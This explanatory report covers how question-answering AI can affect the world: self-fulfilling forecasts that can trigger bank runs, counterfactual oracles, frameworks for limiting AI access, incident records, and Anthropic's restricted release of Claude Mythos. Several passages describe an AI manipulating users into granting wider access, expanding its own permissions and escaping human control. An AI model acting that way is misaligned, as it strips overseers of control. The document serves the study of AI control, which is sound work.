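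No trader had read what the models wrote. The market received roughly the news that an AI had found something serious, and a message that short can still have high stakes. By the standard used earlier for attribution, the models' answers were a cause, since without the findings the agencies would have had nothing to announce. But vague official wording, an executive's posts and borrowed money made the fall much larger. Four Bitcoin wallets that had been dormant since about 2010 also became active that week, which may have added to the alarm. The episode is therefore good evidence that an answer can move markets even if no trader reads it, but it doesn't show much about what a system could achieve by choosing its answers for that purpose.

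A less dramatic but perhaps longer-lasting effect is that companies are upgrading their encryption sooner. Anthropic and OpenAI are now moving their systems to newer encryption standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned, and Cloudflare moved its deadline from 2029 to 2027. Many engineers will spend the next year on work they would otherwise have done later, because of text that almost none of them will read.

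### Forecasts that change what they forecast

The bank Standard Chartered once cut its year-end forecast for Bitcoin from $100,000 to $60,000. Some investors presumably sold after reading this, which would have pushed the price towards the forecast. A question-answering system could have the same kind of influence whenever people act on its predictions.

Juan Carlos Perdomo and colleagues named this *performative prediction* in 2020. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) informally defines a prediction problem as performative if the act of predicting changes how likely the different outcomes are. Standard machine learning assumes that this doesn't happen, which is fine for predicting tomorrow's weather. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) gives two examples where the assumption fails. House prices respond to a property website's published estimates,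 and a severely ill patient's prognosis can affect the treatment and so the patient's chance of survival. A forecast can also make itself wrong, as when drivers hear that a road will be busy and avoid it.

The economist Oskar Morgenstern thought that this made reliable economic forecasting impossible, since any forecast with enough authority would change the economy it described. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a history of the idea, recounts the answer that three other scholars gave. Write *f*(*p*) for the probability that an event happens if somebody publishes a forecast of *p*. A forecast is *self-consistent* if

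*p* = *f*(*p*),

so that it is accurate once people have reacted to it. If *f* changes smoothly, with no jumps, at least one such forecast exists. For example, suppose regulators respond to warnings about a bank, so that its chance of failing drops steadily from 0.9 after a forecast of 0 to 0.1 after a forecast of 1. A forecast of 0.5 is then self-consistent.

More than one forecast can be accurate when the forecast itself affects the outcome. Suppose depositors withdraw their money if a published forecast puts their bank's probability of failure at 0.5 or higher. The bank fails with probability 0.99 if they withdraw it and 0.05 otherwise. A published forecast of either 0.05 or 0.99 would therefore be accurate.

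A common way to reward accuracy is the logarithmic score, which penalises a forecaster by −log₂ of the probability they gave to whatever happened. Somebody who said 0.99 pays 0.01 bits if the bank fails and 6.6 bits if it survives. These are the average penalties for four possible forecasts:

| Published forecast | Chance that the bank fails | Average penalty in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
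| 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.58 |
| 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.08 |

Forecasting a 0.99 chance of failure, which causes a bank run, earns the best score. The average penalty for a self-consistent forecast equals the remaining uncertainty about the outcome, and there is less uncertainty when the bank is nearly certain to fail than when it will probably survive. If a panic made the bank fail only 90% of the time, the penalty for forecasting 0.9 would be 0.47 bits, and a forecast of 0.05 would score better. So rewarding accuracy favours the disaster only when it is the more predictable outcome.

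The score can favour an inaccurate forecast. If the bank's chance of failure is 0.3 + 0.5*p*, where *p* is the forecast, the only self-consistent forecast is 0.6, with an average penalty of 0.97 bits. A forecast of 0.82 has a lower penalty, 0.92 bits, although the bank then fails only 71% of the time. Exaggerating the risk makes the outcome more predictable, which lowers the penalty by more than the forecast's error raises it.

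Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that accurate forecasts of social events are always attainable, no matter how the forecasts influence people, but are often undesirable. In the bank example, a forecaster who gives each of 100 such banks a 0.99 chance of closing will be almost perfectly accurate, and about 99 of the banks will close.

Whether an AI would make such a forecast depends on how its developers train it. If they score it only on past events, its answers cannot change the outcomes, so it gains nothing from causing a panic. This is one reason Bengio and colleagues want a training objective that is independent of real-world interactions. An incentive to influence events appears if the developers publish the system's forecasts, wait to see what happens and adjust the system to improve its score. Even then, it may not learn to exploit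 its influence. In a comment on Alexander's review, David Krueger, then studying the problem for his doctorate, argues that feedback from the world does not by itself make a system try to influence the world. For example, the system may be built to disregard later consequences.

A model can cause harm even without that incentive. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes a cycle in which a model's predictions affect its surroundings, and the next version is trained on the resulting data. Suppose the first version mistakenly forecasts a 0.6 probability of failure for every bank. Depositors panic, 99% of the banks fail, and engineers retrain the model on those results, so the second version forecasts 0.99. If the first version had forecast 0.3, only 5% of the banks would have failed, and the second version would have forecast 0.05. Nobody rewarded the model for causing failures, but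 its initial forecast still determined how many banks failed.

The jump at 0.5 also depends on how many depositors take the forecast seriously. If nobody reads it, *f* is flat and the system doesn't affect the bank. A system that has been right about the last 50 banks will probably affect the next one more, for the same reason that the plant operator follows advice more often when it is usually right.

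### An oracle that predicts a world without its answer

*Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rorke, 2017) proposes a way to remove an oracle's incentive to influence events through its answers. Its *counterfactual oracle* can receive a reward only when nobody reads its answer. A random device occasionally hides the answer, say for one question in 100, and the designers then wait for the outcome and score the hidden answer against it. When people see the answer, the oracle's reward doesn't depend on what happens next.

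To score well, the oracle has to predict what will happen if its answer stays hidden. Suppose the bank fails with probability 0.05 when no forecast is published. A hidden answer of 0.99 cannot cause a panic, and its average penalty would be 6.3 bits, compared with 0.29 for an answer of 0.05. The oracle should therefore answer 0.05 every time, because it can't predict which answers the device will hide. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams (2019)* makes the same point with a causal diagram. No arrow leads from the actual state of the world to the oracle's reward, so the oracle cannot increase its reward by influencing that state.

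The drawback is that the oracle forecasts what would happen if nobody read its answer. This is usually what people want from a warning. If the oracle predicts that a flood will drown 40 people, and the town evacuates and nobody drowns, the warning has worked. But if the town also asks how many beds to prepare for evacuees, the oracle will predict how many people would leave if nobody read its answer, and the town could prepare far too few beds.

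Hiding answers also has drawbacks. If the device hides one answer in 100, the designers need about 100 questions for each one they can score, and somebody may have urgently needed the hidden answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant that hides answers only inside the model the system uses for planning, so people always receive them. The result then depends on how well that model represents a world in which nobody reads the answers.

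Using several oracles can bring the problem back. Suppose two oracles forecast the same bank, and each has a separate device for hiding its answer. If the first predicts that the second will publish 0.99, it should also predict a panic even when its own answer stays hidden, so its best answer is 0.99 too. The same is true of the second, so the two can cause the run they predict. Hiding both answers together would prevent this. Armstrong and O'Rorke accept that using multiple oracles requires special precautions, and that each task has to be a separate episode.

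The design also doesn't limit what people can do with a correct answer. A counterfactual oracle has no incentive to manipulate someone who asks how to break a cipher, but if it answers correctly, that person can still break the cipher.

### Readers and programs

A system that only answers questions has no actuator in the narrow sense, but its output can still affect the world through the people who read it. The strict version of the claim therefore applies only if nobody ever reads the answers, which would make the system useless. For the limiting version, it matters who the readers are and how much depends on what they do.

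A system without an actuator can also be given one later. For example, an investor could install a program that sells Bitcoin whenever an oracle's forecast drops below a certain price. This can happen with any system whose answers other people's software can read.

Better answers will probably attract more readers. In difficult subjects, those readers may also be less able to judge the answers. Moshkovitz, for example, needed an AI to help her read an AI's proof. Alarming answers could instead make people warier. Sabin (2026) warns in *AI's growing "cry wolf" problem strikes again* that after several scares about AI and computer security, fewer people may believe the next one, even if it is as serious as it sounds.

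In the cryptography case, Anthropic and OpenAI also restricted who could read their models' findings. They strengthened the safeguards that stop the models from helping to develop cryptographic attacks, and OpenAI's chief research officer reportedly told staff to stop using its AI on the mathematics underlying RSA and elliptic curves. These measures kept a dangerous method from the public while engineers began replacing the encryption. They can only work for a limited time because, as the companies noted in their statement, American laboratories are not the only ones doing this research.

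## Limiting what an AI is connected to

Anthropic and OpenAI protected a dangerous method by limiting who could read their models' answers. The same idea could apply to any AI. If a system needs an output channel to have an effect, people can reduce its effects by closing some channels or never opening them.

Owners can often limit an AI's connections quickly. A company can delete an AI's email account in a minute, whereas training a less dangerous model could take months. Whether such limits keep working as the AI becomes more capable depends on who controls its connections and whether it can obtain more.

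### What a system could do and what it can do now

Sharkey and colleagues designed their framework for auditors, who have to judge whether an AI is dangerous before it does damage. The framework starts from a system's effects on the world and works back through their causes. The effects come from the system's behaviour, which depends on its capabilities, tendencies and access. Those depend on earlier decisions about training, security and release, so an auditor can look for problems at each step.

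They distinguish absolute, contextual and reachable capabilities by how each depends on access. A system's contextual capabilities depend on the access it has now, and its reachable capabilities depend on all the access it could obtain starting from that access. Its absolute capabilities depend on neither.

A company sets *a*₀ when it disconnects an AI, but what the AI can eventually do depends on *a*₁. Suppose an AI can only exchange typed messages with an office manager. If the manager will never give it anything else, *a*₁ is the same as *a*₀ and the limit holds. If he would share the password to the company calendar if the AI offered to arrange his meetings, *a*₁ already includes the calendar. A more capable AI might think of better offers, so *a*₁ can grow with *c* while *a*₀ stays the same.

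In this framework, a system's access depends on its users, its tools, how it learns and what guardrails surround it. One guardrail is a rule that the system must ask a person before it spends money, runs code or starts new copies of itself. The way a system learns is easy to overlook, but a model that learns by talking to people has access to them before its release.

Sharkey and colleagues recommend an audit whenever someone proposes widening a system's access, even if the model itself hasn't changed. A developer might let trusted evaluators use a new model first, then some customers, then the public, and stop if the results at any stage looked dangerous. However, behavioural tests can reveal a dangerous ability but cannot rule one out, so an auditor who approves wider access is partly guessing what the system will do with it.

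### The Loss of Control Playbook

Stix and colleagues concentrate on access for the practical reason that it is much easier to check than capabilities are. Policymakers can find out whether an AI has an email account, for example. They could instead try to prevent AI from escaping human control by limiting its capabilities, but researchers don't agree on which capabilities matter. Some think an AI would have to be able to copy itself to escape, and others don't. Researchers also haven't agreed on thresholds, or on how to judge a system with several moderately worrying capabilities.

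They also ask policymakers to consider what the AI is for and where it works. An AI that only transcribes old documents for an army is less worrying than one that helps the same army choose targets. They would reject some uses whatever the benefits and safeguards, such as direct control of nuclear weapons.

An AI that can send and receive email can communicate with other people and organisations. One that can create cloud accounts and manage login credentials can give itself more computing resources or raise its own level of authorisation. Neither AI could do these things without its connection. Cloud access is more worrying in one respect, because the AI can use it to widen its own access without anyone making another decision. An AI with only email would usually need a recipient to agree.

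Stix and colleagues recommend that, before granting a system any access, the owner ask whether the task requires it and consider every action it would make possible. The owner can then use permissions to rule out some of those actions. Considering every action is hard when the access is an email account, since the possible actions include sending any message anyone could write. That is a good reason to follow their other advice, to give a system only the permissions its task needs.

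They also warn that advanced future systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting more access or permissions. A limit would then depend on the judgement of the people who can lift it. A company could reduce this risk by reserving such decisions for a few well-informed employees who don't work with the AI every day. The AI would find it harder to influence them, but they would still depend on what its users told them.

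Stix and colleagues expect limits on access to help now and in the near future, but to become less effective as AI improves and the rewards for connecting it grow. They think society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which some AI has, or could get, enough capability and access to cause a loss of control if something goes wrong. The AI might have goals its developers didn't intend, or it might simply malfunction. They argue that because nobody can rule out malfunctions, people should assume one will eventually happen.

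That conclusion depends on the risk staying high. If the chance of a disaster were 1% every year, the chance of at least one in a century would be about 63%. But if the yearly chance started at 1% and fell by a tenth each year, the chance of a disaster ever happening would stay below 10%. Limits on access could therefore help a great deal even if they only worked temporarily, provided that people used the time to make the systems safer.

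### Records of past incidents

Records of AI incidents give some idea of where harm has come from so far. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases, covering January 2016 to September 2026. They mainly wanted to know whether companies warn investors about the harms their AI causes, so they focused on 1,901 incidents involving companies that had filed reports with the US Securities and Exchange Commission both before and after the incident. They used an AI model to classify each incident by where the harm arose, and checked a sample of its classifications against a human coder's.

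| Where the harm arose | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| In the AI system's own capabilities and outputs | 1,107 | 58% |
| In people's interaction with the system | 472 | 25% |
| In wider effects on society | 315 | 17% |

(The breakdown leaves out seven incidents involving risks that companies had stopped disclosing.)

Access played a part in at least some of the 1,107 incidents. They include most of the system failures in the data, and dozens of those failures involved Tesla. A car's software can cause a crash only because somebody has connected it to the car's controls. A software error and the connection that lets it do harm can both be causes of the same incident.

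Other incidents required only the ability to show people text. In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die. Removing its software tools would not have prevented this. In the same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. So many people rely on search results that changing their order can threaten a newspaper's income. Sharkey and colleagues therefore count the number of users as part of a system's access.

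The databases rely on news coverage, so they miss harms that journalists don't report. The set of 1,901 incidents also excludes companies that don't file with the Commission. One of these is OpenAI, which had more incidents in the full collection than any company in the smaller set except Google's owner, Alphabet. Deliberate misuse makes up 43% of all 9,001 incidents but only 8% of the 1,901, partly because many reports of misuse don't name the company behind the AI. The counts in the table are therefore a poor guide to misuse, which limits on users are mainly meant to prevent.

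The counts don't measure severity, since a misleading picture in search results and a fatal crash each count as one incident. They also don't show whether widely connected systems are more dangerous, which would require knowing how many systems of each kind there are and how much people use them.

These records are even less informative about rare disasters. If a type of catastrophe had a 1% chance of happening each year, there would be about a 90% chance of seeing none in the period the databases cover. Its absence from the records would be weak evidence about the risk even if AI had stayed the same, and future systems may be more capable and more widely connected.

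### Why limits on access are hard to keep

Limiting an AI's access also makes it less useful. Removing an assistant's email access stops it from sending dangerous messages, but also from answering ordinary ones. This loss of usefulness mainly affects the AI's owner and users, while much of the benefit goes to strangers who never learn that they avoided a harm. Commercial pressure to connect capable systems is therefore likely to lead many owners to allow wider access than would be best for everyone.

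Competition makes it harder to keep an AI disconnected. A company that does so may lose customers to one that doesn't, and the public may end up no safer. Stix and colleagues expect similar pressure between countries, whose governments may fear losing a strategic advantage. A law requiring such limits would remove the disadvantage of being careful, but only among the companies it covers.

The owner of an AI also has to control every copy of it. If a developer publishes a model for anyone to download, each user decides what to connect it to, and the developer can't undo the release. Sharkey and colleagues would allow such a release only after an audit shows that the risks are small enough. The audit would have to cover tools that don't exist yet, because somebody may connect the model to them years later.

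Permissions that are harmless on their own can be dangerous together. For example, an AI that can both read confidential customer files and publish online could leak the files to the public, which it could not do with only one of those permissions. Twenty permissions can form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, so someone who approves each permission separately will check only a small part of what the AI can do. Stix and colleagues suggest future research on which combinations create more risk than the sum of their parts.

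Closing one channel may also leave others open. Sienicki and Sienicki accept that blocking an essential step reduces the risk from a particular route, but say that assessing the overall risk requires examining the alternatives too. If a company stops an AI from making payments but lets it email the accounts department, the AI can still ask the accountants to make them.

### Claude Mythos Preview

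Anthropic's release of Claude Mythos Preview is an example of limiting who can use a model. In April 2026 Anthropic decided not to make the model generally available because of its large increase in capability, and gave access only to a selected group. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* names a dozen launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic itself, and mentions over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to use the model to find and repair weaknesses in important software before attackers could exploit them.

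Anthropic's Project Glasswing restricted Claude Mythos to security researchers. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, calls this a "differential access program". The model was as capable as before, but far fewer people could use it, and those who could had good reasons to use it for defence. Anthropic said the restriction would give the software industry time to prepare, and the developer Willison (2026) supported it in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

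Defenders seem to have used the time they gained while Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release. Epoch AI found that the number of serious flaws recorded for 21 notable organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for using Mythos Preview, so people may have found more flaws partly because they searched more. One company reported that some small models that anyone can download could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised. Where that is true, withholding Mythos Preview gave less protection.

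The restriction probably mattered more for exploiting flaws than for finding them. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks, and Epoch AI estimates that the model is 3 to 13 months ahead of the earlier trend (90% interval). If other developers follow that trend to the same level, one company's restriction could keep this ability scarce for about that long. After that, its scarcity would depend on what those developers did.

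Enforcing the restriction was also difficult. Fortune (2026) reported within weeks that some people were using the model without authorisation, though not for cyberattacks. Each organisation on the list adds employees and contractors, so the limit becomes harder to enforce as the list grows. By early June the list had grown from about 50 organisations to roughly 200 in more than 15 countries, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*.

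On 9 June Anthropic moved from limiting who could use its newest model to limiting what most people could use it for. It released the model in two forms, Claude Mythos 5 to the selected organisations and Claude Fable 5 on general sale. On Fable 5, separate AI systems look for requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. A weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers those requests instead.

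Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) points out that less than three months before the release, Anthropic had considered no existing safeguards sufficient. The April restriction was still useful, since Anthropic spent the interval improving its safeguards and defenders spent it repairing software. But it shows how briefly such a restriction may last, even at a company that takes the danger seriously. Anthropic doesn't expect the new safeguards to be perfect, but hopes that getting around them will be slow and expensive enough for it to notice and respond.

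The safeguards affect fewer than 5% of sessions on average, but they affect some users more than others. If biologists accounted for 3% of all sessions and nearly all of those triggered the safeguards, the average could still be low, but biologists would hardly ever get the better model's help with their work. Anthropic planned to let some biomedical researchers use the model without the biology safeguards, which would reduce this problem but require Anthropic to decide whom to trust.

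The US government soon imposed a stricter limit. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) reports that the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to force Anthropic to withdraw both models. They returned on 1 July. Anthropic could withdraw the models because it had sold access to them without letting anyone download them. If thousands of people had already downloaded copies, nobody could have withdrawn them.

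### Limiting access or limiting capability

Another option is to make the model itself less capable of doing harm. Anthropic tried a version of this with a later model, Claude Opus 5, by intentionally keeping cybersecurity tasks out of its training, according to *Claude Debuts Another Opus*. A model that never learns to break into computers cannot do so for a thief, a careless employee or a customer who gets past the safeguards.

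It is hard to remove one ability from a model without harming useful ones. Anthropic says Mythos Preview's strength in cybersecurity comes directly from its general skill with software, since a model that can understand and change complicated programs can also find their weaknesses. Leaving out the most obvious training tasks may therefore remove only part of the ability. Anthropic apparently didn't rely only on leaving out tasks, because Opus 5 also hands suspicious requests to Opus 4.8, though less often than Fable 5 does.

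The best argument for limiting access is that it can separate good uses from bad ones. A software company can use a model to repair a flaw while someone who would exploit the flaw has no access to the model, whereas a less capable model would help neither of them. An owner can also widen access gradually and reverse a mistake. A limit can work even if nobody knows exactly how capable the system is. In the toy model of an adviser, for instance, keeping an AI away from high-stakes decisions lowers the maximum effect it can have, however well it chooses.

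The best argument for limiting capability comes from Sharkey and colleagues' example of the system with a single terminal. Its owners could hardly cut its access further without making it useless. But if it is capable enough to talk researchers into giving it an internet connection, its reachable capabilities are dangerous even though its contextual ones are small. Sharkey and colleagues conclude that developers should be careful about building highly capable systems at all, and that even testing them for dangerous abilities becomes riskier as they improve. The example is hypothetical, and nobody knows how capable a system would have to be to do this.

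Limits on capability also require fewer people to be careful. Suppose that 1,000 companies use a model, and each has a 0.1% chance per year of giving it dangerous access by mistake. If the mistakes are independent, there is about a 63% chance that at least one company makes one in a given year. If the model lacked the ability to exploit that access, those mistakes would be less dangerous. But this protection lasts only until another developer trains a model with the missing ability.

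Limiting a model's access seems better than limiting its capability if the model stays on its developer's computers and is unlikely to obtain more access by itself, because this preserves more of the model's benefits and the developer can tighten the limits if something goes wrong. How capable to make the model matters much more if the developer intends to publish it, or if it might persuade people to connect it to more things.
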